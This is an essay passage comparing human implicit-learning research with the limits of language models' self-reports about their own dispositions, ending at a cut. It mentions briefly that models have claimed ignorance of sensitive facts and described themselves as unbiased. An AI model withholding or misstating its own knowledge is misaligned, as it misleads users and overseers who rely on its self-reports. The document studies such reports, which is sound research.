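# Human implicit learning as an analogy for the limits of language models' self-reports

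## What is being compared, and how would the argument run?

Implicit learning improves what people can do without giving them a matching ability to say what they have learned. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly in how people learn grammars, motor skills and attitudes. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, similarly acquire habits in training and can describe only some of them when asked. The human research may help explain why, but how much it can explain depends on what the two cases share.

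An English speaker says "a big red ball", never "a red big ball", and hears the mistake at once when a learner makes it. The same speaker will probably hesitate or invent something when asked for the rule, which is roughly that size comes before colour. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the psychology (Augusto, 2011), treats this as the standard case, in which most native speakers cannot say what rules they follow but are very good at spotting errors.

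In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues trained a language model, a version of Google's Gemma 2, to gamble, for example by picking a large reward at 50 percent odds over a smaller certain one. Then they asked it, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" Its answers matched its choices, even though the training had contained no questions about the model itself. Jan Betley and colleagues had devised the test earlier in 2025.

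The model can state its habit, whereas the speaker cannot state the rule they follow. This difference is awkward for anyone who expects machines to resemble people here, and a reason to be careful about terms before arguing from one to the other.

### Knowledge, memory and self-report

Implicit knowledge guides performance, but its holder can put it into words only partly or not at all. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that its holder can state and use deliberately. Augusto instead distinguishes the two by conscious access. For example, a patient with blindsight, who reports seeing nothing in part of the visual field, may guess correctly that there is a cross on the screen but still be unable to say "I see a cross". For people, the two definitions mostly agree. For models, the definition based on words is safer because it lets an experimenter test what a model can state without first deciding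 whether the model is conscious.

Memory researchers draw a related distinction between declarative and procedural memory. Declarative memory holds facts and events, which people can normally recall consciously. Procedural memory holds skills and habits, and can be observed only through better performance. According to *Language Analytic Ability, Print Exposure, Memory and Comprehension of Complex Syntax* (2024), the prevailing view is that vocabulary belongs to the declarative system and grammar to the procedural one.

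The evidence does not quite support treating "procedural" and "implicit" as synonyms. The founding case is H.M., a patient who could form no lasting memories of events after surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, and he improved over three days while remembering nothing of the earlier sessions. But *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013) points out that H.M. received spoken instructions every time and used them, so his skill relied on explicit knowledge that he afterwards forgot. Grammar is not a clear example either. *Explicit but Not Implicit Memory Predicts Ultimate Attainment in the Native Language* (2020) calls the link between implicit memory and grammatical ability "somewhat elusive" and cites a meta-analysis of 665 participants in which the average correlation was only 0.27.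 The speaker's inability to explain adjective order therefore does not show which memory system is responsible.

A self-report is a person's or a model's statement about its own behavior, dispositions or internal processes. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, evaluate self-reports by two criteria. The first is faithfulness, the degree to which the report matches actual behavior. They train a model to choose on behalf of invented characters, such as Gregor Samsa shopping for a washing machine, and estimate from its choices how much weight it gives to noise, price and three other attributes. They also ask the model to state those weights, and they measure faithfulness as the correlation between the estimated and stated weights. This compares the reports with what the model does, which may differ from what its trainers intended.

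The other virtue is grounding: the state or process that the report describes must also be what causes the report. Atkinson and colleagues keep the word "introspection" for reports that have both. A report can easily have one without the other. They describe a possible "correct confabulator", a model whose account of itself is accurate but comes from somewhere else. (Confabulation is a sincere-sounding explanation that is not based on the real cause of the behavior.)

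Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behavior across nine evaluations, such as whether they would give way under pushback. Predictions were equally good when the question was about "capable AI agents in general", and other models' answers about themselves predicted a given model's behavior at least as well as its own answers did. Any accuracy could therefore have come from a decent theory of AI assistants. Such reports show no sign of privileged access, meaning information about oneself that an equally informed outside observer lacks. Atkinson and colleagues prevent this kind of inference by drawing the characters' preferences at random, so a model can't work them out from common sense about washing machines.

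### What training changes inside a model

A language model takes in a text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights are the numbers that determine how it computes those probabilities from the text. Training sets the weights through a very large number of small adjustments, and afterwards they stay the same whatever text comes in. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text, so they change from one text to another.

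Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute in layers. The larger of the models that Atkinson and colleagues studied has 64. At each position in the text, the model maintains a vector, or long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds something to it. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token, so anything that affects the model's words has to pass through the residual stream.

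Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. Bozoukov and colleagues, like many others, leave the original weights alone and train a small correction to them, an adapter. Where a layer used to multiply its input *x* by a table of weights *W*, it now computes

*h* = (*W* + (α/*r*)*BA*)*x*

Here *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* and *A* are two thin tables of sizes *d* × *r* and *r* × *k*, and α sets the strength of the correction. Training adjusts *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *dk*. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table with *r* = 1, that means 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. With *r* = 1, the adapter can only add a varying amount of a single fixed vector to the layer's output. A taste for gambling can consist of nothing more than this addition. The adapter contains no explicit rule "prefer the lottery", just as a speaker's head need not contain the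 explicit rule "size before colour".

### Why a report may be missing

Maia and Cleeremans (2005), in *Consciousness*, drew the corresponding distinction for both brains and artificial networks. Long-term knowledge is stored in the strengths of the connections between units. It drives behavior by producing patterns of firing, but no other system can inspect it directly. They suggest that people cannot list the rules of their native grammar because that knowledge is stored in the connections.

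A report can be missing because the content is not represented in the form needed to answer the question. Dehaene and Naccache (2001) give an example. People can tell where a sound comes from, and their brains work this out partly from the delay between its arrival at one ear and at the other. The delay is built into the lengths of nerve connections. A listener can report that the sound came from the left, because the brain actively represents the location, but can't report the delay, because nothing in the brain represents it in a form that could become a statement.

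Content can also be active but unavailable to speech. Dehaene and Naccache use the theory of a global workspace, a limited-capacity store that broadcasts its contents to many processes, including speech. On their account, a group of neurons may represent something accurately but lack the two-way connections with the workspace needed to report it. Their examples include a visual pathway that guides the hand using accurate information about an object's size and shape, even though the person may be completely unaware of that information.

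The third possibility is that the holder could report the content but withholds it, as people do when they keep secrets. Atkinson and colleagues note that models have claimed ignorance of sensitive facts and have described themselves as unbiased. This is a problem of honesty, or of what developers have trained a model to disclose, and we can learn little about it from human implicit learning. The analogy concerns content that is unrepresented or cut off from report. But a failed self-report looks the same in all three cases, so it does not by itself show which one applies.

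### Ryle, Polanyi and Budding

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle would have objected to the word "implicit". In a 1945 address, *Knowing How and Knowing That*, he argued against the view that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then applying it. In his example, a clever chess player teaches a stupid opponent every maxim there is. The opponent can recite them all but still plays badly, because applying a maxim also takes intelligence. If that intelligence meant considering a further rule, that rule would need applying too, and no intelligent act could ever begin. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something does not consist in knowing a set of truths. He called it a "shuffle" to say that the skilled player knows the maxims "implicitly", because this still treats the skill as knowledge of truths.

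If that is right, the speaker in the opening example has no unspoken statement of the rule in mind, and stating the rule would be a separate accomplishment from following it. The definition of implicit knowledge given above can still hold, because it requires only that someone perform a task and fail to put what guides the performance into words. It becomes misleading when someone pictures the knowledge as a statement already formed but inaccessible. Psychologists adopted Ryle's distinction but changed it. *The Role of the Thalamus in Declarative and Procedural Linguistic Memory Processes* (2021) credits Ryle with describing two forms of memory, whereas his 1945 argument concerns what makes an action intelligent.

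In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, starts from things that people know but cannot tell, such as how to keep their balance on a bicycle. A cyclist may have no idea how this works, or a wrong idea, and still ride. The wrong idea deserves as much attention as the missing one, because a cyclist who offers it is confabulating. People also struggle to tell how they recognize a face. The British police of the time helped witnesses reconstruct faces with a file of 550 facial characteristics, but the resulting picture was still only one clue among others. Polanyi's explanation is that people rely on such particulars to attend to something else. He does not equate this with unconsciousness, because a skier racing downhill is intensely aware of every limb but still cannot say what principles keep him upright. The often-quoted line "we can know more than we can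 tell" comes from Polanyi's later book *The Tacit Dimension*.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that a language model can have tacit knowledge, in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. Davies was answering an objection to Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammar. W. V. Quine had objected that many different sets of rules fit the same behavior, which leaves open what makes one of them the set a speaker really follows. Davies's answer is that the pieces of behavior a rule describes must have a common cause. Suppose a network completes many sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". It has tacit knowledge of the fact if one internal component is responsible for all those completions, but not if it has memorized each sentence separately. An experimenter can tell the difference by altering the component and seeing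 whether all the answers change together.

Davies thought that neural networks would fail, because a word like "coffee" produces a different pattern of activity in every context, leaving no shared property to trigger a shared cause. Budding replies that the patterns need only be close to one another, and that transformers place similar meanings close together. The main evidence is an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited the weights of a middle layer to change a single fact. The edit also changed most of the model's answers to paraphrased questions and left most unrelated answers unchanged. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere were about as effective, so the experiment may not show where the fact is stored.

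The argument seems sound, but it establishes less about self-report than the word "tacit" suggests. For Davies and Budding, knowledge is tacit when an observer cannot simply read it off the system. The system may still be able to state that knowledge, as a model does when it says the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Harry Collins and Simon Thorne use the word differently. As *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarizes their view, judging which scientific papers to take seriously depends on conversations within small expert groups, which language models cannot currently access. Knowledge of that sort would be missing from the model altogether.

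### The analogical argument

The argument from people to models can be put in four steps:

1. People acquire dispositions that they cannot state.
2. They cannot state them because of some feature of how the knowledge is stored or accessed.
3. Language models share that feature.
4. So language models will have dispositions that they cannot state.

The evidence for premise 1 comes largely from experiments such as artificial grammar learning, in which people study letter strings made by hidden rules and then judge whether new strings follow them. Premises 2 and 3 must refer to the same feature, not just a loose resemblance between brains and networks. That feature must also be enough by itself to prevent a report. If it prevents reports in people only in combination with something that models lack, the conclusion does not follow. The conclusion can apply only to *some* dispositions, since the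 gambling model described its own. The argument also does not work in reverse. If models turned out to lack the feature, they might still be unable to report their dispositions for reasons that have no human counterpart.

The literature offers several candidates for the feature:

- The knowledge is in the connections, and only its effects ever become active. This is the proposal of Maia and Cleeremans, and the first of Dehaene and Naccache's two conditions.
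- The knowledge is active but has no route to the workspace, and so none to speech.
- The knowledge has no internal parts. Augusto reports the view that an implicit representation of "*P* and *Q*" is a single block, which its holder cannot take apart into *P* and *Q*.
- The knowledge is tied to the surface of the task. Augusto lists inflexibility among its marks, with performance collapsing when an experimenter alters the task.
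- The learning is slow. *Behavioral Signatures of Memory Resources for Language* (2022) contrasts declarative learning, which can take a single trial, with a gradual kind that shows only in changed behavior.
- The knowledge is in the wrong place in the order of processing. This candidate comes from research on models. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that a model can report a preference once training has stored it in layers early enough for the model's existing machinery for putting things into words to use it.

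## What have people been shown to learn without being able to say it?

The analogy's first premise is that people acquire dispositions they cannot state. The standard experiment on this dates from 1967, when the psychologist Arthur Reber wanted a laboratory version of language learning, with rules that no participant could have met before. *Implicit Learning*, by Paul Reber, Laura Batterink and colleagues, describes the result as unexpected. Participants became sensitive to the structure of the material but did not seem to know that they had.

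### Reber's letter strings

Reber's strings came from a finite-state grammar, a small machine that moves between numbered states and prints a letter with each move. Here is a simplified version of a grammar that appears in Perruchet's review *Implicit Learning* (2008):

- State 1 (start): print M and go to state 2, or print V and go to state 3.
- State 2: print T and stay in state 2, or print V and go to state 4.
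- State 3: print X and go to state 2.
- State 4: stop, or print R and go to state 3, or print T and stop.

Any route from the start to a stop gives a legal string. For example, the machine can print M to reach state 2, print T twice while staying there, and print V to leave, which gives MTTV. A route that starts with V can give VXTV, and a longer one that passes through state 3 twice gives VXVRXVT. The string MXVT is illegal because M takes the machine to state 2, where it can print only T or V.

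In the study phase, participants see legal strings and try to memorize them. Nobody tells them that there is a grammar. Knowlton and Squire (1996) used a fairly typical procedure in *Artificial Grammar Learning Depends on Implicit Acquisition of Both Abstract and Exemplar-Specific Information*. Participants saw 23 strings of two to six letters, one at a time for three seconds each, and had up to three attempts to write each one down from memory. Then they went through the whole set again.

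The test phase began five minutes later. The experimenter told participants that a set of complex rules had produced the strings, and asked them to judge 32 new strings by "gut feeling". Half of the new strings were legal. Healthy adults accepted 63.5 percent of the legal strings and 41.5 percent of the illegal ones, so they were correct about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Most experiments of this kind report accuracy between 60 and 70 percent, so the learning is modest, but it is very reliable. Allen and Reber found in 1980 that people still had some knowledge of a grammar after two years.

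When asked for the rules, participants can say little. Some believe they were guessing, and others, according to Kelly (1997) in *Experiments in Implicit Learning*, give explanations that cannot account for how well they did, like Polanyi's cyclist with a wrong theory of balance. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, calculated how accurate a person would be using only the rules participants had volunteered, and found that this fell short of the participants' own scores. Researchers disagree about whether more searching questions would have drawn out the rest.

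### How much gets into words

A person described as "unable to describe the rules" might be able to describe none of them or most of them. In 1989, Robert Mathews and colleagues found a way to measure how much learners could describe. Their learners practiced for several hundred trials over four weeks, stopping at intervals to give instructions for someone else on how to choose the right strings. Other people, who had never studied the strings, then attempted the task using only these instructions.

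The listeners' accuracy shows how much of their knowledge the learners managed to put into words. For example, if guessing gives 50 percent, and a learner scores 70 and a listener 60, then the learner's instructions gave the listener half of the learner's advantage over guessing. In the actual experiment, the listeners did better than chance but worse than the people who had instructed them, so the learners could state part of what they knew, but not all of it.

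A weakness of the method, which Ryle's chess example illustrates, is that following advice takes skill. A listener may forget a good instruction or apply it clumsily, and the score then understates what the learner said. Atkinson and colleagues' measure of faithfulness avoids this problem because nobody has to act on the model's report.

### A repeating sequence and a sugar factory

Tasks very different from learning letter strings give a similar result. In the serial reaction time task, which Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer introduced in 1987, a light appears in one of four positions and the participant presses the matching key as fast as possible. The positions follow a repeating ten-step sequence, though they seem random.

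Wierzchoń, Gaillard and colleagues (2012), in *Manipulating attentional load in sequence learning through random number generation*, report that responses usually get steadily faster with practice, then slow down sharply when the experimenter changes the pattern. Someone who had merely become quicker at pressing keys would stay quick under any pattern, so participants must have learned something about the original one. Unlike in the grammar task, participants never have to make a judgment, so they can't be relying on a vague feeling that something looks right.

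It is doubtful that such learning is automatic, although textbooks often describe it that way. Nissen and Bullemer found almost no learning of the sequence in people who had to count tones at the same time. Many later studies did find some, including all three experiments by Wierzchoń and colleagues. In those experiments, learning was weaker when participants had a second task, and weaker still when that task was producing random numbers instead of counting tones. The extra load had no detectable effect on how well people could generate the sequence themselves afterwards.

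Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent (1984) had people run an imaginary sugar factory on a computer. On each round the participant chose the size of the workforce, saw how much sugar the factory produced, and tried to bring output to a target of 9,000 tons and hold it there. The program computed output as

*p*ₜ = 2*w*ₜ − *p*ₜ₋₁ + *e*

where *w*ₜ is the current workforce in hundreds, *p*ₜ is the current output in thousands of tons, *p*ₜ₋₁ is the output of the round before, and *e* is a random error of −1, 0 or 1.

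The minus sign makes this hard. Suppose the factory last produced 6,000 tons and the manager hires 900 workers. Without the error, output becomes 18 − 6 = 12, or 12,000 tons. If the manager keeps the same 900 workers, the next output is 18 − 12 = 6, or 6,000 tons, and output keeps alternating between the two figures. To hold output at the target, the manager has to adjust the workforce to the previous output every time, which is not how people expect a factory to work.

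With practice, people got better at controlling the factory but not at answering questions about how it worked. Berry and Broadbent also gave some participants a verbal explanation, which improved their answers but not their control. This is a stronger result than if people had only failed to explain what they had learned. If they had a single body of knowledge that was merely hard to express, practice should have improved their answers at least a little, and instruction should have improved their control.

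However, Berry and Broadbent found limits to what practice taught in later work that Kelly reviews. They gave people tasks with the same underlying equation but different cover stories. Learning carried over between two tasks about dealing with a person, and between two transport tasks, but not between a person task and a transport task. Knowing the equation would have helped equally with all the tasks, so people seem to have learned something closer to a set of responses suited to a familiar kind of situation.

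### Learning in amnesia

All of these participants had healthy memories, and healthy people acquire implicit and explicit knowledge at the same time. Paul Reber (2013) points out that this confounds attempts to define implicit learning by what people are conscious of. A participant might remember many of the studied strings and use those memories in the test. Patients with amnesia mostly lack such memories, so studying them makes it easier to see what people can learn without them.

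H.M., who learned mirror tracing, was the first well-known case. He also got better at identifying words he had studied, although he could not remember seeing them (Curtis, 2017, *Reinterpreting selective impairments in memory*). In 1980, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire had several amnesic patients practice reading words printed in mirror image. The patients improved about as fast as healthy people and kept the skill for months, though they remembered the words and the practice itself very poorly. Cohen and Squire described this in Ryle's terms, as a dissociation between knowing how and knowing that. Amnesic patients also learn the repeating sequence in Nissen and Bullemer's task.

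Judging a letter string seems more like an intellectual decision than drawing or reading, which are skills of hand and eye. In *Intact Artificial Grammar Learning in Amnesia* (1992), Knowlton, Ramus and Squire gave the grammar task to 13 amnesic patients and 14 healthy people. The patients judged new strings as well as the healthy people did, but were worse at recognizing the strings they had studied.

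However, someone could judge strings by remembering common pairs and triples of letters, without remembering any whole string, and the patients might have remembered these fragments normally. Knowlton and Squire tested memory for the fragments directly, and in another experiment they changed the letters between study and test. The figures below are percentages, and a range covers two pairs of grammars.

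| | Amnesic patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Legal strings accepted | 62.5 | 63.5 |
| Illegal strings accepted | 43.8 | 41.5 |
| Letter fragments recognized correctly | 57.7 | 67.4 |
| Strings judged correctly, same letters as in study | 57.2 to 60.9 | 59.9 to 65.5 |
| Strings judged correctly, new letters | 54.6 to 57.3 | 56.1 to 60.7 |

In the first experiment, the patients were nearly ten points worse at recognizing fragments but less than two points worse at judging strings. Knowlton and Squire conclude that conscious memory for fragments makes no difference to the judgments, but the results do not quite establish that. The patients still recognized some fragments, and their recognition score of 57.7 percent is about as far above chance as their accuracy on the strings, roughly 59 percent. In the experiment with changed letters, they were also 3.1 points behind overall, a difference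 just short of statistical significance. Knowlton and Squire suspect interference, since the same patients had already learned several similar grammars. They may well be right, but it is hard to tell with only nine patients.

### One memory store or several?

Psychologists usually conclude from amnesia that the brain has separate memory systems. Amnesia impairs performance on one kind of task and spares it on another, so they infer that the first relies on a declarative store and the second on a procedural one. Many consider this settled.

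Curtis argues that a single store could produce much of the same pattern. In MINERVA 2, an older model on which Curtis builds, every experience leaves its own trace. A test item is compared with all the traces at once, and the strength of the response is

*I* = Σ *S*ᵢ³

where *S*ᵢ is the similarity between the test item and trace *i*. Cubing makes close matches count far more than distant ones. Amnesia, on this view, is poor encoding, so that each trace is missing many of its details. Recognizing a particular item suffers badly, because it depends on one damaged trace matching closely. Judging whether an item belongs to a category suffers much less, because many traces contribute and their gaps tend to average out.

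Curtis tested the idea in simulations and in healthy people given less time to study, which made their encoding worse. Both methods reproduced the split between intact classification and impaired recognition. But neither could reproduce a double dissociation, in which one kind of patient fails only the first of two tasks and another kind fails only the second. Simulations of a task in which people complete words from their first few letters also mostly failed. The single-store account is therefore a serious rival explanation for the grammar results, but a weaker one for memory as a whole.

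Even if there are several systems, "procedural" may be too broad a name for what amnesia spares. Knowlton and Squire cite preliminary evidence that patients with Huntington's disease, which damages a brain region involved in habits, learn artificial grammars normally. They suggest that grammar learning relies partly on fluency: a string with familiar parts seems more acceptable because it is easier to take in. If so, grammar learning is more like recognizing a word quickly than like riding a bicycle.

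The amnesia findings also do not fully support the premise they are meant to support. The patients could not remember what they had studied, which is different from being unable to state what they had learned. Most people know that Paris is the capital of France but have no idea when they found out. Similarly, a language model has no record of its training sessions but can state many facts it acquired in them. Amnesia shows that performance can survive without memory of the learning episode. The evidence that learners cannot state the knowledge itself comes mainly from people with healthy memories, in the grammar and factory tasks.

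### Rules, whole strings or letter pairs

An experimenter needs some idea of what learners know before claiming that they cannot state it. Reber argued that they absorb the grammar itself in an abstract form. If he was right, a correct report would describe the four states and the moves between them, and hardly anyone gives such a report.

Lee Brooks proposed instead that people store the studied strings whole and accept new ones that resemble them. To separate resemblance from legality, Vokey and Brooks (1992) included legal strings unlike any in the study set and illegal strings that differed from a studied one by a single letter. Resemblance and legality each made people more likely to accept a string. But strings that resemble a studied string also tend to share its common letter groups, and when Knowlton and Squire (1994) equalized those groups, the effect of resemblance disappeared.

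That result favors letter fragments. The small grammar above permits only ten of the 25 possible pairs of its five letters. A participant who has noticed nothing except that X never follows M can reject MXVT with no notion of states or moves. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, thought this far more plausible than unconscious rule-learning. People in conditioning experiments apparently have to notice that one event follows another before they learn the connection, and it would be odd if they could extract a complex grammar without noticing anything. (Augusto disputes part of this, on the ground that people can acquire likes and dislikes by conditioning without such awareness.)

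Perruchet and Pacteau tested the idea by showing one group only a list of letter pairs taken from the strings. Nobody could have worked out the grammar from it, yet the group's judgments did not differ from those of people who had studied the full strings. A second experiment used illegal strings made of legal pairs in the wrong places. In the small grammar, TTVT would be such a string, because TT, TV and VT are all permitted but no string can begin with T. People were very bad at rejecting these strings but did better than chance, so they had also learned a little about position.

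The same issue arises in Reber's strongest evidence for rules. The strings in any study set are only a sample of what the grammar can produce, so some letter pairs are more common in the sample than in the grammar as a whole. Reber and Lewis reported in 1977 that participants' knowledge matched the frequencies of the whole grammar, including strings they had never seen. Perruchet and colleagues repeated the analysis in *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge* (1992), with people who had studied only a list of letter pairs. They found the same pattern of correlations, which came from biases in the procedure and so could not be evidence of rules.

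People can also seem to have learned a rule when they have learned something correlated with it. McGeorge and Burton (1990) had people do arithmetic on four-digit numbers, all of which contained exactly one 3. Participants were then shown pairs of new numbers and told that they had seen one of each pair before. They tended to choose the number with a 3, though none of them could say anything relevant about the digit. This looked like unconscious knowledge of the rule, but Wright and Burton (1995) noticed that numbers with a 3 also contain fewer repeated digits. If the other digits are drawn at random from the remaining nine, about 31 percent of numbers with one 3 contain a repetition, compared with 54 percent of numbers with none. At least some of the participants' success came from avoiding repetitions, and those who relied on this would have been right to say that they knew nothing about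 the 3.

Kelly looked for similar learning in everyday life, such as which way heads face on stamps and coins, and found no evidence of it. Kelly allows that implicit learning could be a laboratory artifact, or that people may learn such regularities differently outside the laboratory. Native speakers' command of adjective order makes it hard to believe that all implicit learning is an artifact. But native speakers have had years of practice with their language, while people don't need to know which way the head on a coin faces.

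Familiar fragments do not fully explain which strings people accept. Knowlton and Squire gave each test string a "chunk strength", the average number of times its pairs and triples had appeared in the study set, and chose legal and illegal strings with nearly equal averages, 7.2 and 7.0. Participants still preferred the legal ones. Chunk strength made little difference for legal strings, with healthy people accepting 64.6 percent of those with familiar fragments and 62.5 percent of those with unfamiliar ones. It made a large difference for illegal strings, where the figures were 54.9 and 28.1 percent. Knowlton and Squire accept that some other feature of the studied strings, such as longer fragments, could explain the preference for legal ones.

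This is why they changed the letters. If M becomes C, T becomes F and V becomes K, then MTTV becomes CFFK, which shares no pair with anything in the study set. People did worse with new letters, but even the amnesic patients, who could hardly have been working out the substitutions consciously, remained above chance. Infants can do something similar. Gary Marcus and colleagues (1999) played 7-month-olds three-syllable sequences such as "ga ti ti", then sequences made of new syllables. The infants listened longer to "wo fe wo", which broke the pattern, than to "wo fe fe", which kept it.

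So people do learn something abstract, though it need not be the grammar. Knowlton and Squire suggest that learners pick up where letters may repeat or alternate, which would be enough to make CFFK look familiar. The best-supported view is that people acquire a mix of common fragments, some knowledge of how strings begin and end, and a feeling for patterns of repetition. There is little evidence that anyone learns the grammar's complete set of states and moves.

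Dienes and colleagues found that people's judgments of isolated parts of strings were enough to explain how well they classified whole strings. A participant who says "I don't remember seeing M next to X" may therefore be accurately reporting what guided the judgment, even though an experimenter looking for the grammar would count the answer as a failure. Researchers could make the same mistake with language models. Someone who fine-tunes a model usually chooses the examples with a rule in mind, but the model may learn only a by-product of that rule, as McGeorge and Burton's participants did. If the model then fails to state the rule, its self-report could still be faithful.

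## Is the knowledge really out of reach, or was the test too weak?

People who judge letter strings by familiar letter pairs haven't learned the grammar's rules, so asking them for those rules reveals little about what they are aware of. Sceptics suspect that many learners could have stated what they were using if asked the right question, and that apparent unconscious learning is largely a product of poor tests.

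### Asking about pairs instead of rules

Perruchet and Pacteau made this case in *Synthetic grammar learning*. Their best-known result is that people who studied only letter pairs judged strings as well as people who studied whole strings. That result depends on excluding illegal test strings whose first letter cannot begin a legal string, since a list of pairs doesn't show which letters can come first. With those strings included, the pairs group was right 57.2 percent of the time and the whole-strings group about 62 percent. Without them, the figures were 61.0 and 59.3 percent. The exclusion is reasonable because Perruchet and Pacteau never denied that people also learn which letters can come first.

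Another of Perruchet and Pacteau's experiments tested whether people are aware of the pairs. Fifty-eight people studied the strings for ten minutes, then rated each of the 25 possible pairs on a six-point scale, from certain that it had not appeared to certain that it had. Pairs from the strings averaged 4.4 and the others 3.3. Perruchet and Pacteau then used each participant's ratings to simulate someone who rejects any string containing a pair they don't recognize. The simulated judgments were about as accurate as real ones from the first experiment, scoring 18.9 against 17.2 on a scale where guessing gives zero.

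The letter pairs people could recognize were enough to produce judgments of the usual accuracy. It is less clear whether that knowledge was conscious. Perruchet and Pacteau acknowledge that recognition tests may overstate explicit knowledge, because a pair can get a high rating just for looking familiar. If a learner can pick VX from a list but would never have thought to mention it, their knowledge of the pair falls somewhere between implicit and explicit.

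Don Dulany and colleagues had come closer to asking for reasons in 1984. Their participants underlined the part of a string that made it legal, or crossed out the part that made it illegal, and the marks predicted their judgments very well. But a crossed-out T in MVRTR could mean that T is wrong in fourth place, that the pair RT is wrong, or several other things.

### Two conditions for a fair test

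Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, turned such objections into two requirements. Before concluding that people are unaware, an experimenter must show that the awareness test covers the information that actually improved their performance (the information criterion) and that it can detect all the relevant conscious knowledge (the sensitivity criterion). The sensitivity criterion is hard to prove, so they accept an awareness test that is at least as sensitive as the performance test. In practice, this means keeping the materials and cues of the two tests as similar as possible and changing only the instructions.

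They applied both criteria to an experiment by Pawel Lewicki and colleagues (1987). A target appeared in one of four quarters of a screen, and participants pressed a button to show where it was. The trials came in sets of seven, and the locations on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 together determined the location on trial 7. Over 4,608 sets, participants became faster on the seventh trial, and they slowed down when the experimenters changed the rules, but none could state a rule.

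Lewicki and colleagues counted people as aware only if they could give a complete set of four locations and the one that followed. Shanks and St. John noticed that trial 6 alone helped predict the next target. When the trial 6 target appeared in one particular quarter, the next target was twice as likely to appear in a certain two quarters as in the other two. Someone who had noticed only this could predict the right two quarters two-thirds of the time instead of half. They would respond faster, but would still count as unaware even if they described exactly what they had noticed. The test was also not sensitive enough, because a verbal question provides none of the cues (the screen, the keys, the rhythm of responding) that were present during the task.

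Perruchet and two colleagues found a similar flaw in a later experiment from Lewicki's laboratory. As a side effect of the complex rules, the target tended to visit every location before revisiting any. This simple pattern explained the faster responses, and people could use it when asked outright to predict the next location.

Asking people while they are still learning creates a different problem, because the questions can draw their attention to the relationships being tested. In a 1990 study by Frank Baeyens and colleagues, people seemed to be aware of 18 percent of the relationships between stimuli when the experimenters tested them only afterwards, and 77 percent when they also had to give estimates during learning.

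Some researchers have studied patients under general anesthesia to avoid relying on questions. In 1990 John Kihlstrom and colleagues played patients pairs of related words about 67 times during surgery. The patients could not reliably recall or recognize the pairs later. But when they heard the first word of a pair and said whatever came to mind, they gave the second word more often for pairs played during surgery than for other pairs. Two years later, another group used the same procedure with a different anesthetic and found no effect. Shanks and St. John mention a review of more than 20 such failures and suspect that some of the successes came from patients who were not fully unconscious.

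They concluded that nobody had satisfactorily established unconscious learning in any of the areas they reviewed. The information criterion is hard to dispute, but the sensitivity criterion has a problem. The more closely an awareness test resembles the performance test, the easier it is to pass with whatever knowledge produced the performance, conscious or not, so a test similar enough to satisfy the criterion may no longer measure awareness.

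### Knowing without knowing that one knows

In *Implicit learning: Below the subjective threshold*, Dienes and Berry (1997) agree with the sceptics that well-chosen questions bring out what people know about letter grammars. But they argue that people can answer such questions correctly without realizing that they know the answer, and that this is closer to what most of us mean by "unconscious". They discuss two ways to test for it.

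The first is the guessing criterion. After each judgment, participants say how confident they are. If they do better than chance on the judgments they call pure guesses, they have some knowledge they do not recognize as knowledge. Dienes and three colleagues found this with letter strings in 1995, and about a third of the responses met the criterion.

The second is the zero-correlation criterion, which C. Chan introduced in 1992. Under this criterion, knowledge is implicit if people's confidence is unrelated to their accuracy. People who had memorized strings were as confident when wrong as when right, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.20. People told to look for rules were no more accurate, but their correlation was 0.54. When memorizers rated letter pairs instead of whole strings, the correlation was 0.47, which suggests that people have explicit knowledge of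 pairs, as Perruchet and Pacteau claimed.

Later results have been mixed. One study found that people were reliably more confident when they were right. Dienes and colleagues obtained Chan's result mainly when the strings were longer than three letters and appeared one at a time. Dienes and Berry suggest treating the correlation between confidence and accuracy as a matter of degree, since it may be hard to find conditions in which it is exactly zero.

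Both criteria have weaknesses. The guessing criterion depends on what people mean by "guess", and someone who feels 55 percent sure may well use the word. In that case, above-chance accuracy shows weak conscious knowledge. The zero-correlation criterion depends on finding no relationship between confidence and accuracy, and careless or inconsistent confidence ratings will hide one that exists.

Showing that the two kinds of knowledge behave differently would be more convincing. Neil Hayes and Donald Broadbent seemed to do this in 1988. Participants tried to make a simulated person friendly, and in one version of the task the person responded to the participant's previous move instead of the current one. People could explain the ordinary version but not the delayed one. When the rule changed partway through, people who had to produce random digits or letters at the same time found it harder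 to adapt in the ordinary version than in the delayed one. Without this extra task, adapting was harder in the delayed version. Green and Shanks could not replicate this in 1993. But the 1995 study of letter strings found a related difference. Producing random numbers while judging strings made people less accurate when they had some confidence in their answers, but not when they were guessing.

Confidence tests also do not measure whether people can state what they know. An English speaker who rejects "a red big ball" is certain and correct, so the knowledge counts as explicit by either criterion, even though the speaker cannot state the rule. Dienes and Berry deal with this by separating awareness of knowing from awareness of what one knows. An experimenter interested in self-reports has to ask about both.

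### Trying not to use what one has learned

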